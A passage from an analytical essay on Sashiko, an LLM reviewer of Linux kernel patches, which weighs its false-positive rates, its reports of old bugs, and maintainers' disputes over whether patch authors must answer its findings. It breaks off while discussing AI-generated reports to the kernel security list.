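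| Gushchin, May | 1,500 email threads | 85% true, 10% false, 5% low-value |

### How they got these numbers

The documentation's figure comes from "limited manual reviews". If the team had checked 100 findings and judged 15 of them wrong, the true rate could still be from about 8% to 22% because of sampling error alone.

Morton searched the memory-management list for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko. In 22 cases, the patch's author had replied that it needed changes. Two authors said theirs didn't, and a few more said their patch was fine but other code needed changing. One reply was unclear, and 10 to 15 authors hadn't answered yet. Morton called this a really high hit rate.

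The 60% figure comes from Stoakes, who counted ten unanswered emails as misses. That gives 22 out of 35, or 63%. Excluding them gives 22 out of 25, or 88%. A change also isn't always a bug fix. An author may add a comment or rename a variable because the person asking for it also decides whether to merge the patch.

Stoakes's own 50% figure is an impression from reading reviews of his and other people's patches. He complained that one review was full of useless points and included a "silly hallucination" about `VM_WARN_ON_ONCE()`, a macro that prints a warning when something unexpected happens. Sashiko had apparently treated the macro as usable as a condition, which it isn't, because its definition discards the result. Someone who knows the macro can dismiss this error in seconds, but anyone else has to look up the definition.

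Gushchin's sample is far larger, but the result depends on which threads were in it. By May, Sashiko was emailing only the lists whose maintainers had asked for it, and maintainers who already liked the reviews were more likely to ask. Replies could cause a bigger problem if he used them to decide which findings were true, because patch authors have a reason to answer a good finding but can easily ignore a baffling one.

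As a made-up example, suppose Sashiko makes 1,000 findings, of which 600 are real, and authors discuss 60% of the real ones and 15% of the false ones. The discussions then cover 360 real findings and 60 false ones, so Sashiko looks 86% accurate when the true figure is 60%. The bias could also go the other way, since some people fix real bugs without comment and write back only to complain.

Gushchin measured an accuracy of almost 97% for findings that Sashiko graded critical or high. This fits Stoakes's suggestion in March that memory-management maintainers should consider only those two grades, and only when a finding would be quick to check. But if Gushchin is right, most of the lower-graded findings must also be true. If a third of all findings were critical or high, for example, about 79% of the rest would have to be true for overall accuracy to be 85%. Maintainers who ignored the lower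 grades would therefore miss many real, though less serious, problems.

### A rate per review is not a rate per finding

Morton counted a review as a hit if it led to any change. Stoakes objected that a review with one good comment and three bad ones would count as a hit, even though the author would still have had to read all four.

We can estimate how much this matters. In the memory-management sample from April, 204 reviews contained 466 findings, or about 2.3 each. Let p be the chance that a finding is real, and assume that each finding is right or wrong independently of the others. A review then contains at least one real finding with probability 1 − (1 − p)^2.3. Setting this to 60% gives:

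(1 − p)^2.3 = 0.4, so p = 1 − 0.4^(1/2.3) ≈ 0.33

If 60% of reviews contain a real bug, only about a third of the findings need to be real. This calculation is an illustration, not another measurement of Sashiko. Using the 88% figure, which excludes unanswered emails, raises the share of real findings to about 60%. Stoakes's 50% lies between the two, so his impression is compatible with Morton's count.

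The weakest assumption is that the findings in a review are right or wrong independently of each other. If the model is wrong about how a patch is supposed to work, everything it writes about that patch may be wrong. In the extreme case, where all the findings in a review are right or wrong together, a rate of 60% for reviews would mean a rate of 60% for findings. Reviews also vary in length, which raises the estimate slightly above a third.

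A rate per review can make Sashiko look more accurate than it is. By the same formula, if half of all findings were wrong, about 80% of reviews would still contain at least one correct finding.

### When a true finding is still noise

Part of the disagreement is about what "wrong" means. Gushchin told Stoakes that many of the issues Sashiko raises are real but not worth anyone's time, and that people will disagree about which ones. He compared them with syzkaller's open bugs, which usually number in the hundreds and are certainly real, though many are low priority.

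David Hildenbrand, who does the most memory-management reviewing by Stoakes's count, complained in the same thread that Sashiko's comments were either "wrong stuff" or unrelated to the patch, and that both were a waste of time. He wanted it to report only serious regressions, and only with extremely high confidence.

Two people can agree about every finding and still disagree about Sashiko's error rate, because they may count different things as errors. In a hypothetical set of ten findings, five are real bugs in the patch, two are real bugs in older code nearby, one is a correct but trivial remark, and two are false. The error rate is 20% if only false findings count as errors, as in the documentation, and 50% if every finding that didn't help with the patch counts, as in Stoakes's tally.

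The flash memory maintainers' experience fits this. In August, after Sashiko had been running on their mailing list for some weeks, Raynal wrote that it had made many interesting findings and was "worth enabling for sure". He thought most of the findings were correct, but that they didn't always justify another version of the patch.

I think this explains more of the gap than either side's counting errors, but probably not all of it. Stoakes also described the bad half as potentially "violently wrong", and memory management code may be harder for the model to review than the average driver's code.

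### Old bugs in someone else's code

Brian Exelbierd, who wrote *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, suspected that something besides false positives was annoying developers. He thought reviews might be reporting bugs that the patch authors hadn't created, or repeating the same old bugs across reviews.

To test this, he fetched Sashiko's data on all 406 patch series from the memory-management list and on a sample of 500 from LKML, as of 1 April 2026. Of the memory-management reviews, 252 had findings, and he could get the full text of 204.

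An LLM wrote his sorting script, which used about 50 fixed text patterns, such as "not introduced by this patch" for a pre-existing bug. If a finding matched both the pre-existing category and another one, the script labeled it pre-existing.

The 9% of findings about pre-existing bugs all came from 19% of the reviews. In those reviews, they added about 19 lines and took up 28% of the text on average, though in a few they took up more than three quarters.

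The study's figures suggest that most reviews with such comments had only one, since about 42 findings (9% of 466) were spread across about 39 reviews (19% of 204). LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026), a short notice about the study, reported instead that these reviews often had several.

In the comments on that notice, a reader called pm215 objected that the method undercounts old bugs. The script counts a bug as old only if Sashiko labels it that way. The reader linked to a review of a light-sensor patch in which every comment was about existing problems, half of them in lines that the patch showed only as context. Sashiko hadn't labelled these problems as old, so the script would presumably have attributed them to the patch.

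Exelbierd agreed that his script would miss this example. He had avoided using an LLM to judge the findings because he would have had to train and check it extensively before trusting its answers. That seems reasonable for a quick study, but it means the 9% figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

### Does it keep repeating itself?

Exelbierd compared the text of findings across 16 subsystems on LKML, each with at least five reviewed patches. Only one pair was similar enough to count as duplication, and it came from two similar patches by the same author. He called the idea of recurring bugs "dead" and doubted that a larger sample would change that.

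But developers do complain about repetition. Ts'o had asked for a way to mark known issues, and in August Raynal complained that he had no way to tell Sashiko that something was a hallucination and it should "stop bothering us with this".

Some developers object to new comments from Sashiko, though they sound as if they are objecting to repeated ones. Hildenbrand, like Lever, was annoyed when a new version of a series got new comments, which he called "new slop". A search for duplicates wouldn't find these comments.

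The method could also miss true repeats. The model writes each review from scratch, so it might report that "the lock stays held on this path" one week and that "returning here leaves the mutex locked" the next. A person would recognize the same bug in both, but comparing their wording might not reveal the match. The data also came from the public service's first weeks, when few neglected functions would have been patched more than once. I would trust the result for near-identical text, but not much beyond that.

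Sashiko can raise a bug that developers already know about. In June, after Wei Yang sent a small memory-management fix, Morton passed on what he called an "off-topic complaint" from Sashiko about the surrounding code. Yang had already posted a patch for the first of the complaint's two parts a day or so earlier, in a separate thread. He wasn't sure about the second, so he asked another developer, Balbir, to look at it.

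Stoakes complained that similar remarks had taken up a lot of time on other series and interfered with getting them merged, because working out whether a point is valid takes time. He asked whether subsystems could turn the feature off. He also suggested that Balbir could have an AI search all the code that handles this kind of memory for similar bugs. That would allow the search for old bugs to continue without interrupting the review of somebody's patch.

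### Who has to fix them?

Exelbierd observed that when you learn of an old bug from a review, you become the person who was told about it. Ignoring a use-after-free looks bad even if it has been there for ten years, and fixing it may mean learning code you had no plans to touch.

Some authors do fix these bugs. In May, Kiryl Shutsemau of Meta sent the six fixes that Stoakes replied to, for bugs that Sashiko had found while reviewing a new feature for tracking how programs use memory. The kernel got six bug fixes that nobody had planned, but Shutsemau had to carry them at the front of the feature series up to version five, until reviewers asked for them to be separate.

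Paul McKenney, a veteran kernel developer, commented under LWN's notice that unrelated bugs still need fixing, but perhaps not by the patch's submitter, especially a new one. Finding someone else is difficult, since old bugs often survive because nobody is looking after the code.

The planned solution is a database of pre-existing bugs. Sashiko could record each old bug there once, then leave it out of later reviews or mention it in a single line. Maintainers could work through the list when they had time, and newcomers could pick bugs from it to work on.

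This feature doesn't seem to exist yet. The feature list for Sashiko 0.2.5 doesn't mention it, and in late August Raynal was still complaining that old issues appeared at the same "level" as new ones. However, Sashiko could already list old issues under their own heading, as it did in the live-patching review.

To maintain the database, Sashiko would have to recognise a bug it had seen before, even if it had described the bug in different words and other patches had since moved the code. It would also need to remove bugs once somebody fixed them, or the list would soon fill up with bugs that no longer exist. If nobody owns the list, it could end up like syzkaller's, with hundreds of real bugs left unfixed.

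### The time it takes to prove a machine wrong

Each false finding takes time to disprove. Stoakes pointed out that the issues are often too complicated for anyone but an expert to judge, so the work falls on the people who are already busiest. Meanwhile, Sashiko can keep producing findings as long as someone pays for tokens.

By 1 April, 252 memory-management reviews had findings. At 2.3 findings each, they would contain about 575. If half were invalid and each of those took 15 minutes to dismiss, developers would have spent 72 hours on them, or nearly two working weeks for one person. The 15 minutes is my guess, and the total time is proportional to it. Developers would also have received almost 290 valid findings.

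Morton thought a 50% hit rate was "plenty high enough" to justify the time spent on Sashiko's reports, even if it meant merging less code. His first rule is not to add bugs. In April, after Brost gave the same figure for graphics, Morton added that he'd be happy with a much lower rate.

A simple calculation supports him. If checking a finding takes 15 minutes and a bug that gets into the kernel takes somebody five hours to deal with, then Sashiko saves as much time as it uses when one finding in twenty is real. But the people who check the findings don't save those five hours themselves, and they have less time for other patches. Stoakes's example was a rule that every reviewer must go over each patch twice, with more scrutiny the second time. This would catch more bugs but double the review time.

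Gushchin asked developers to imagine a system that finds every bug but is wrong 20% of the time, which he thought most would find attractive. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that. Still, the false-positive rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a tool is worth using, because people will tolerate more false positives from a tool that finds every bug than from one that misses half of them.

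Too much noise can also make people miss real findings. LWN commenter pm215 (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, recalled a paper in which the original developers of Coverity, a commercial static analyser, stressed that users who see too many false positives stop paying attention to the tool, even when it is right.

### Does anyone learn from a false positive?

In *Everyone insane or what?*, mirabilos (2026) mocked the idea that a 20% error rate was fine. Paolo Bonzini, commenting as pbonzini (2026), replied that a maintainer's review also has false positives, but "we just call them questions". He said most developers he had talked to found Sashiko's false-positive rate acceptable. He also said that on one of his own patch series it had found six things worth changing, including a few small bugs and some places that needed better comments.

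The reply from pm215 was that answering a person's mistaken question teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false positives are "pure loss".

Exelbierd reached a similar view in a second post, while trying to define a false positive. He first defined it as any substantial comment that doesn't lead to a change in the code, but a question can make everyone more confident in a patch or reveal a problem to fix elsewhere. He then tried a definition based on burden, counting any comment that someone had to read and that changed nothing. This failed too, because when two people argue about a patch and leave it as it was, at least one of them has usually learned something, and neither would call the conversation a waste.

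Exelbierd thought that benefit mostly disappears with an LLM, because the developer does the work of checking and the model doesn't change as a result. If a maintainer insists on an answer, the developer also has to make a show of defending correct code to a tool that can't be persuaded. He thought this would be too much for most people.

He suspected that feeding the arguments back into training wouldn't help much, because Sashiko seldom raises the same finding twice, and because when a model backs down, you can't tell whether the argument mattered or the model would have agreed with any objection. The first reason relies on his duplication result and overlooks corrections that apply to more than one finding. A line in the memory-management guide explaining that `VM_WARN_ON_ONCE()` has no usable result would prevent that mistake in reviews of every later patch, however it was worded.

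However, calvinowens (2026) wrote in *Neat* that having to reject false positives had often been "a productive learning exercise", but accepted that someone in a hurry might see only the lost time. Brost likewise found that even Sashiko's mistaken comments were generally helpful because they challenged the assumptions in a patch. Torvalds, quoted by irogers, thought there is probably a reason for the question when Sashiko flags something needlessly.

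So a developer can learn something from disproving a false report, even if Sashiko doesn't. How much they learn probably depends on what they already know. Someone new to a driver who spends half an hour proving that a lock is safe learns how the locking works, but Stoakes already understood `VM_WARN_ON_ONCE()`, so he had little to learn about it.

Exelbierd proposed letting developers dismiss a finding because it "smells like bullshit", without having to prove it wrong. They could keep a private tally, so that someone who kept dismissing one kind of warning and later had to fix that kind of bug would notice the blind spot. He worried that others would use such records against the developers.

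The drawback is that authors judge their own code. In an April discussion of where to send reviews, which includes Morton (2026), *skip redundant sync IPIs when TLB flush sent them*, Yosry Ahmed pointed out that Sashiko may be right but fail to convince the author, in which case other reviewers should see the finding too. A public dismissal seems safer than a private one and takes the author no longer to write.

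### Would it help to have someone filter the findings?

In July, Laurent Pinchart suggested that somebody should triage Sashiko's output before it reaches patch authors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (2026). Gushchin objected that this would make the tool less useful, and Torvalds sided with him.

Having maintainers filter Sashiko's comments would protect patch authors from nonsense, but the maintainers would still have to read it. The flash memory maintainers tried this, picking out the comments that mattered and passing them on. By late August, Raynal was tired of the "check, copy & paste dance" and wanted Sashiko to reply to everyone, including the author, like an ordinary reviewer. Michael Walle, who had preferred the filter, agreed to the change and wondered how authors would react.

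This example comes from only one fairly small subsystem. But Raynal didn't want the job of sorting the findings, even though he liked the reviews and thought most of the findings were correct. A maintainer who thinks half of them are noise would want that job even less.

### When authors "fix" correct code

Besides taking up time, a false finding can lead a patch author who believes it to introduce a bug. Suppose Sashiko reports that a function leaves a lock held, as in the invented sensor driver, but this time the caller is supposed to release it. If the author adds an unlock in response, the lock gets released twice.

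Newcomers are the most likely to change their patches to match Sashiko's hallucinations. Stoakes described an engineer who keeps posting new versions this way until a reviewer tells them to stop. He also asked what should happen when Sashiko's review contradicts a maintainer's. A newcomer with one polite, detailed email from a bot and one terse email from a maintainer may not know which to follow.

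Even a correct finding can mislead an author. The first time calvinowens used Sashiko, it reported a real nesting problem but made some confusing suggestions for solving it. "That's my fault", the developer wrote, adding that reading these reviews takes practice.

Paf thought the worry about harmful changes was overblown, and had not yet seen Sashiko be wrong when it firmly called something a bug. In Paf's experience, its weaker comments tended to be worded tentatively, and often pointed to code that was hard to read. If that is typical, the wording gives authors some warning about which findings to distrust.

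False findings would also have to lead authors to add bugs quite often for Sashiko to do more harm than good. Suppose half of 100 findings are false, authors act on a fifth of the false ones, and half of those changes add a bug. Sashiko would then have caused five bugs and reported up to 50. Reviewers, or Sashiko itself, would probably catch some of the five in the next version. But nobody has published a count of bugs that authors introduced while responding to a Sashiko review, and one would be hard to make because the commit history rarely records why an author changed a line between versions.

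## Should patch authors have to answer Sashiko?

Each kernel subsystem decides what authors must do about Sashiko's findings. Andrew Morton proposed the strictest rule in March 2026, when he said he wouldn't take memory-management patches until their authors had dealt with every question in Sashiko's reviews. Other developers objected, and in July he took at least one fix while still asking whether a finding mattered. The same month, Torvalds said that Linux is not an anti-AI project, but that nobody has to use AI tools.

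### Morton's rule

The dispute began in the replies to an unrelated code cleanup. The kernel usually manages memory in 4 KB pages, but it can also use huge pages, which are 2 MB on most PCs. When a program gives up a huge page, a function called `zap_huge_pmd()` removes it from the program's memory map. On 19 March, Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, posted nine patches to simplify this function and make it report an error when it found an unexpected kind of entry. An earlier bug had produced such an entry, and the function had then tried to follow a null pointer, a failure that gives little indication of the real cause.

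When Sashiko was two days old, Stoakes had already welcomed it and was about to fix some bugs it had found in one of his series. But he found it noisier than Mason's prompts running on Claude, and thought it was too early to have it email the memory-management list. He also said Morton was "already very keen".

At first Morton called it "early days" and said much would depend on how useful authors found the questions. On 21 March, he said that if Sashiko couldn't apply a series to its copy of the kernel, he would wait for a version it could apply. He would not take that version "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted".

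His reason was that the first rule is not to add bugs. Two days later he counted how often authors had changed their patches after he pointed them to a review, and asked how the developers could "possibly not use this".

A patch author could satisfy Morton by explaining why Sashiko was wrong, so a review with no findings wasn't required. But he said all questions, so a remark about a misleading variable name needed an answer as much as a report of a use-after-free.

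The condition about applying patches had a different problem, because a failure to apply is no evidence of a bug. Gushchin told Stoakes that when a memory-management series doesn't name its base commit, Sashiko tries up to five trees in turn: Morton's three (mm-new, mm-unstable and mm-stable), then linux-next, and finally Torvalds's tree. Morton had noticed that version two of a series is hard to apply while version one is in his tree, so an author could have to wait because Morton had accepted an earlier version of the same work. Naming the base commit would often avoid this.

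### The objections

Stoakes suggested holding off on Morton's rule until more than 90% of Sashiko's comments were useful. He thought only about half were, and that under the rule every invalid comment would take up an author's time and often an expert's too.

Requiring patch authors to answer first saves experts some work, but someone still has to decide whether each refutation is convincing, and for a complicated locking question that takes an expert. Suppose Sashiko makes 100 findings, half of them false, and the authors refute all 50 false ones. If an expert needs five minutes to check each refutation, that comes to more than four hours spent on code that was already correct.

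LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* described Morton's idea as a change to the subsystem's review process and said that Stoakes and other sub-maintainers objected. Sub-maintainers look after parts of memory management, while Morton collects the patches and sends them to Torvalds. If Sashiko's findings conflict with the judgment of the sub-maintainer who knows the code best, requiring an answer to every question could give those findings more weight than they deserve.

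Pedro Falcato, another memory-management developer, pointed out that, as far as he knew, memory management didn't require a review from its maintainers or designated reviewers (listed under "M:" and "R:" in the MAINTAINERS file) before merging a patch. Morton's proposal would have blocked a patch if a question from Sashiko was unanswered, but not if none of these people had approved it.

Morton replied that very little unreviewed material reached mm-stable or the mainline. He said people never define "merged", which to him meant adding a patch to mm-stable. Patches in mm-unstable could still change or disappear. He liked to put work into his trees early and let review continue there.

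This makes it unclear how strict the March rule was. Morton may have meant that he wouldn't put a patch in any tree until its author had answered Sashiko, or, much less strictly, that he would let it into an early tree but want an answer before it reached mm-stable. His wording in March suggests the stricter rule, since he wrote about applying patches, but his description of the trees fits the milder one better.

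Stoakes did answer the findings on his own series, which had grown to 13 patches by version three. "I really don't want to have to reply to every bit of noise", wrote Stoakes, in *[PATCH v3 00/13] mm/huge_memory*, before going through the points he wouldn't act on. The first was whether other functions that handle huge pages were vulnerable to a similar problem. That might have been worth asking, but it was about code outside the patch.

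### What memory management did next

In later messages, Morton passed on Sashiko's findings as questions of his own. On 4 July, he replied to a series by Usama Arif that changes how the kernel swaps out huge pages. He wrote that Sashiko had "said a lot about the new code" and might also have found problems in the existing code. He checked one of the older problems, thought it looked real, and asked the people who work on that code to look at the rest.

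On 29 July, Stoakes asked for reviews of two patches for a bug from 2018. Morton said he would add them to mm-new with a note that review was still pending. He then linked to Sashiko's findings and asked whether he should be worried about them. In March he had said he would wait for the answer to such questions before applying anything. He may still have wanted an answer before moving these patches to mm-stable, but he no longer kept every patch out of mm-new until he had one.

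Authors also couldn't always see the reviews they were supposed to answer, and it's hardly fair to require a reply from someone who didn't get the review. In June, Morton mentioned a Sashiko complaint about the code around one of Wei Yang's patches, and Yang had to ask where to find it. Morton apologised and explained how to search for it on the website.

The subsystem seems to have settled on a habit rather than a written rule. Morton reads the reviews, or at least notices when there are findings, and asks authors about the ones that worry him. Authors have good reason to reply because he applies their patches. This also means that a person filters Sashiko's findings before authors are asked about them, though that work falls to Morton.

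His March count supports this habit better than it supports the original rule, because it covered only reviews he had brought up himself. If he mostly mentioned the ones that looked plausible, authors would agree with a larger share of them than if they had to answer every review.

### How other subsystems handle it

It's hard to tell from email settings whether an author must reply. For example, the BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov wanted Sashiko to send every review to the author and the BPF list, but not to the maintainers or LKML. Gushchin said this was to keep traffic down. Everyone on the list can see whether the author replies, but that doesn't by itself require a reply.

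The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux filesystem, first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer, until people were satisfied that there weren't too many false positives. In May, Ts'o said they would ask for copies to go to the whole ext4 mailing list. He said this was a decision for each subsystem, with plenty of precedent.

Subsystems differ more on what they expect from authors:

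| Subsystem | What authors have to do | Rough category |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management | In March, Morton wanted every question resolved or refuted. By July, he was asking about particular reviews. | Proposed as required, later expected when Morton asks |
| Networking | An April proposal told contributors to check the findings before a maintainer had to pass on the same questions. | Expected |
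| KVM | Authors needn't reply unless the maintainers of their part of KVM say so. | Optional |
| Flash memory | Authors needn't follow every recommendation or get an empty review. | Optional, but read by maintainers |
| Media | Two senior developers disagreed in May about whether authors should have to act on findings. | Disputed |

Raynal reported that a fellow flash-memory maintainer had agreed to Sashiko on condition that it "remained a tool". In August, the maintainers agreed to send the reviews to everyone but kept this condition, and authors could still disagree with the findings.

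Some maintainers don't want Sashiko's reviews at all. In the May argument about Reviewed-by tags, Kozlowski said that roughly 80–90% of its findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of the ones he had seen were true, and suggested that Kozlowski ask for Sashiko not to review patches in the areas he maintains. Neither had counted, but both may have described their own experience accurately. If a rule requiring patch authors to answer Sashiko were based on Roeck's experience, someone with Kozlowski's would find it intolerable.

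In the graphics subsystem, a good review from Sashiko doesn't help an author get past the human reviewers. Parts of the subsystem require at least two people to be involved in a change before it goes in. Jani Nikula expected this rule to remain even if developers found a way to record AI reviews. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the kernel's definition of Reviewed-by, suggested a separate "Scanned-by" tag to record them.

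### The argument on the media list

The second dispute was on linux-media, the mailing list for cameras and other video hardware. The main objector was Laurent Pinchart, who had set out his position in Kozlowski's thread in May. He thought maintainers were free to ask for LLM reviews, act on them, and decide for themselves whether these tools were compatible with the ethics of free software. Because this was a personal decision, he was "strongly against forcing patch authors to act on automated LLM review".

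Mauro Carvalho Chehab, a media maintainer, disagreed. He wanted authors to take reports from any bot into account, regardless of who paid for it or what technology it used. He argued that bugs take less work to fix before merging, and that an attacker's LLM could find any security hole that Sashiko can. He thought even a tool with 20–30% of a reviewer's accuracy would be worth having if it was good at finding security bugs.

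But he didn't much like the one review he had received. Sashiko had sent nine replies to his 13-patch series, some with false positives. It had also explained to him why he had written his own patches. As a maintainer, he wanted one short email for the whole series, listing security problems first, then other major issues, then medium ones. He also wanted Sashiko to leave out anything the build bots had already reported.

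Ts'o compared Sashiko with Intel's zero-day bot, which tests kernel changes and had sent its reports to LKML for years. The bot's code was closed, but people put up with that because the reports were useful and Intel paid for the hardware. Pinchart objected that Sashiko is an open front end to closed models. This makes its reports harder to challenge. An author who is told that a patch doesn't compile can run the same compiler to check. With a Sashiko finding, the author can read the prompts but can't inspect Gemini, and has to pay to run it again.

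According to Tom's Hardware, Pinchart cited guidelines from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, when he proposed triage in July. Triage would fit the position he took in May, because maintainers could use an LLM if they wanted to, and authors who objected to LLMs would get only comments that a person was willing to stand behind.

Gushchin replied that this would prevent Sashiko from achieving its purpose of helping maintainers. If the real aim was to keep LLMs out altogether, he wanted to discuss that openly instead of making each use of them more complicated. He thought a document under discussion, presumably the Conservancy's guidelines, took "a very anti-LLM position in general".

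### What Torvalds said

Torvalds answered "Yes", then said that this was not the position of the Linux kernel. Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds* printed the full message. He said he was putting his foot down as the top-level maintainer, and anyone who objected could fork the project (start a separate version of it) "or just walk away". He called AI a clearly useful tool, though he admitted it could be painful for maintainers and kept finding embarrassing bugs. He wanted developers to make these tools help maintainers and to base decisions primarily on technical merit.

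Torvalds said that "we're not forcing anybody to use it", but that he would "very loudly ignore" anyone who argued against others using it. So maintainers may choose whether to turn Sashiko on, but Torvalds won't listen to those who want another subsystem to turn it off.

Some coverage confused the two sides. The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork* said criticism from Gushchin had prompted the message, which makes him sound like an opponent of the tool he built. On the discussion site Lemmy, BartyDeCanter complained that a headline had cherry-picked the email. Another user posted the full text, including the passage from Gushchin that Torvalds was answering. The full text shows that Torvalds was responding to an argument about how people should use a review tool, not announcing a policy on AI-written code.

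The message didn't settle whether a maintainer may require authors to answer Sashiko. Pinchart could say that making an author respond to an LLM's findings forces the author to use the LLM. Chehab could answer that the maintainer is using it and the author is just replying to a bug report. Both could quote Torvalds, but his emphasis on helping maintainers probably favours Chehab, since Pinchart's triage would give maintainers more work and authors less.

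Giacomo Tesio replied on the list that the Linux Foundation's members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had so much money at stake that taking any of the problems with AI seriously would worry them. He thought Torvalds was serving his employers' interests. Torvalds may have a conflict of interest, but that doesn't show whether a particular finding is correct or whether a patch author should have to answer it.

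DeVault (2026) made a more useful criticism outside the thread, in *AI in Linux*. People who oppose AI could once avoid it by writing their patches without it, but DeVault argued that Linux contributors were increasingly expected to respond to AI-generated feedback. DeVault also thought it disingenuous to tell critics to fork the kernel, because nobody could assemble enough people and money to maintain a separate version.

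This seems right for individual authors. Someone with a driver for a new network card can't choose a subsystem whose maintainers dislike Sashiko, because the driver belongs in networking. It is mostly maintainers who are free to use or refuse the tool.

DeVault also objected to the energy use of AI data centres and their effect on hardware prices. The kernel's choice of licence had been political too, DeVault argued, so Torvalds couldn't rule politics out only when it suited him. These objections would apply even if all of Sashiko's findings were correct. DeVault didn't estimate how much of the harm comes from reviewing kernel patches, which would be a tiny part of all AI use, but was more concerned that the kernel's endorsement helps AI companies.

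### From offering reviews to blocking patches

A subsystem can make Sashiko's reviews available, expect authors to read them, require a reply, or refuse to merge a patch until somebody has resolved the findings. People in both disputes tended to talk about "using" Sashiko as if these were all one decision. Each step needs more evidence than the one before, because it gives authors and maintainers less room to ignore a bad review.

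Making Sashiko's reviews available requires the least evidence. A high rate of false positives does limited harm if Sashiko finds some real bugs that people miss and those who don't want the reviews can avoid them. Google's tests and the fixes that developers have credited to Sashiko are enough to justify making them available. The ethical objections remain, but the patches are already public, and anyone with an API key could have a model review them without asking the kernel's maintainers.

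Whether it is reasonable to expect authors to read a review depends on how long it is and how much of it concerns their own patch. An average memory-management review takes a minute or two to read, although checking the code may take far longer. Asking authors to read one seems reasonable when it reaches them by email, but less so when they get nine emails or have to search a website after a maintainer mentions a complaint in passing.

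One strong argument for requiring a reply is that somebody has to check a finding that might be serious, and the author usually knows the patch best. If the author stays silent, the maintainer must either check the finding or hope that Sashiko is wrong. A short reply such as "the caller already holds this lock" saves every later reader from looking it up.

The argument is weaker for newcomers, who may not know whether the caller holds the lock. Their answers might improve with practice, as Pinchart thought newcomers' reviews did. But a beginner who has to answer may guess, or ask another LLM to write a convincing refutation, which would leave the maintainer to judge between the outputs of two models. Letting authors reply "I don't know" would help, provided a person then takes over the question.

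To judge this step properly, we would need to know how often patch authors can settle a finding without an expert, and how long it takes them. Morton's count measures neither, and nor do the earlier estimates of Sashiko's accuracy, since an obviously false finding may take ten seconds to dismiss and a subtle true one a whole day to confirm.

Blocking a merge needs the most evidence, and Google's figures are a reason not to do it automatically. Only 7.6% of the commits that maintainers merged despite a critical warning needed a follow-up fix within 60 days. An automatic block would therefore have stopped about twelve patches that needed no fix in that time for each one that did. Some of those patches probably contain bugs that take longer to show up, but maintainers who looked at the warning and decided to merge were usually right, at least over the first two months.

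The same figures are weak evidence against a rule that a person must look at the warning first. Maintainers had presumably read many of these warnings and rejected the wrong ones, which would explain why so few of the patches needed fixing. It is therefore important that any such rule let maintainers overrule Sashiko. Requiring the author to get a clean review from Sashiko would be much worse, because its next review may raise a new issue.

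### Would a rule for serious findings work?

A subsystem could require replies only to findings that Sashiko rates as critical or high severity. Stoakes, David Hildenbrand and Chehab all gave priority to serious problems, so people who disagree about Sashiko in general might accept such a rule.

It would greatly reduce the work. Take an 18-patch series like Chuck Lever's, and suppose every patch gets an average review with 2.3 findings, a third of them critical or high. The author would have to answer about 14 findings instead of 41. By Gushchin's measurement, almost 97% of findings in these two grades are accurate, so on average fewer than one of the 14 would be false. If he is badly wrong and only half are accurate, the author would still have to refute just seven, compared with about 20 under Morton's original rule at the same accuracy. (The one-third share is invented.)

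The 97% accuracy figure and the 7.6% of patches that needed a quick fix after a critical warning could both be right. Gushchin's 97% is based on findings in email discussions, whether or not anyone had fixed them before merging. Google's 7.6% covers only patches merged with the warning still attached, so it leaves out the ones whose authors had already corrected the bug. A finding can also correctly describe a rare race that nobody hits within 60 days. The 97% may not hold, however, for subsystems that haven't asked for emails.

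A rule for serious findings should also exclude bugs that the patch didn't cause. Otherwise someone who sends a small fix, as Rui Qi did for the live-patching test, would have to answer for an older use-after-free because Sashiko graded it high. Somebody should look at that bug, but an unrelated fix shouldn't have to wait until they do.

This rule would make the grades more important. At present, if Sashiko grades a serious bug "low", a careful author may still read about it and fix it. Under the rule, authors in a hurry would probably skip everything they didn't have to answer. The people who edit the prompts or choose the model would also gain some control over how many patches need a reply, because their changes could shift findings from medium to high. Maintainers who adopted the rule would want to check a sample of the lower-graded findings occasionally.

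The least burdensome requirement would be a single reply per series, covering only the serious findings about the patch itself. The author could fix a problem, explain why it isn't one, or ask for help, and a maintainer would decide whether that was enough. Paolo Bonzini suggested a similar short reply for KVM, but he left it optional. A subsystem could try the requirement for one release and record how long authors spend on their replies, how often they need an expert, and how many findings lead to a fix.

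## How does Sashiko fit the kernel's response to AI-written reports and patches?

Sashiko comments on patches after people post them. During 2026, kernel developers also received a flood of bug reports and patches produced with LLMs, and they made separate rules for each. In May, Torvalds complained that AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security list nearly unmanageable. In October, maintainers agreed to drop the tag that disclosed AI help with a patch. In November, Stoakes gave up reviewing memory-management code because of AI slop.

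News reports often treat these separate issues as one. Posch's October article, for example, discussed the disclosure tag, then Sashiko, and then said Torvalds had defended "this decision" in July. But his July message was about how people should use a review tool, and the maintainers didn't decide about the tag until three months later.

The work and the responsibility fall on different people in each case:

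| Use of AI | Who has to deal with the output | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a patch, as Sashiko does | The patch's author, and any maintainer who has to settle a disputed finding | Nobody signs the review. The author and the maintainer are still responsible for the patch. |
| Reporting a bug | The security team and the maintainers of the code | The person who sends the report |
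| Writing a patch | The subsystem's reviewers and maintainers | The person who signs off on it |

The confusion is understandable, because the same models can do all of this, sometimes with the same prompts. For example, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases and has been on the kernel's security team since 2005, recommended Mason's review prompts to people who want to hunt for kernel bugs themselves (*LLMs and the kernel security process*, slide deck, 2026).

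### The security list in May 2026

The security team runs a private mailing list where people can report a vulnerability before attackers learn about it. AI-written reports were a minor nuisance there in 2025. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman said the team had received an "AI-hallucinated" report that day and estimated that it got about one a week.

By 17 May 2026, when Torvalds announced the fourth release candidate (test version) of Linux 7.1, the main problem was duplicate reports. In his message, which GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reprinted, he wrote that a continued flood of AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. List members spent their time forwarding reports to the right people or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month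 earlier.

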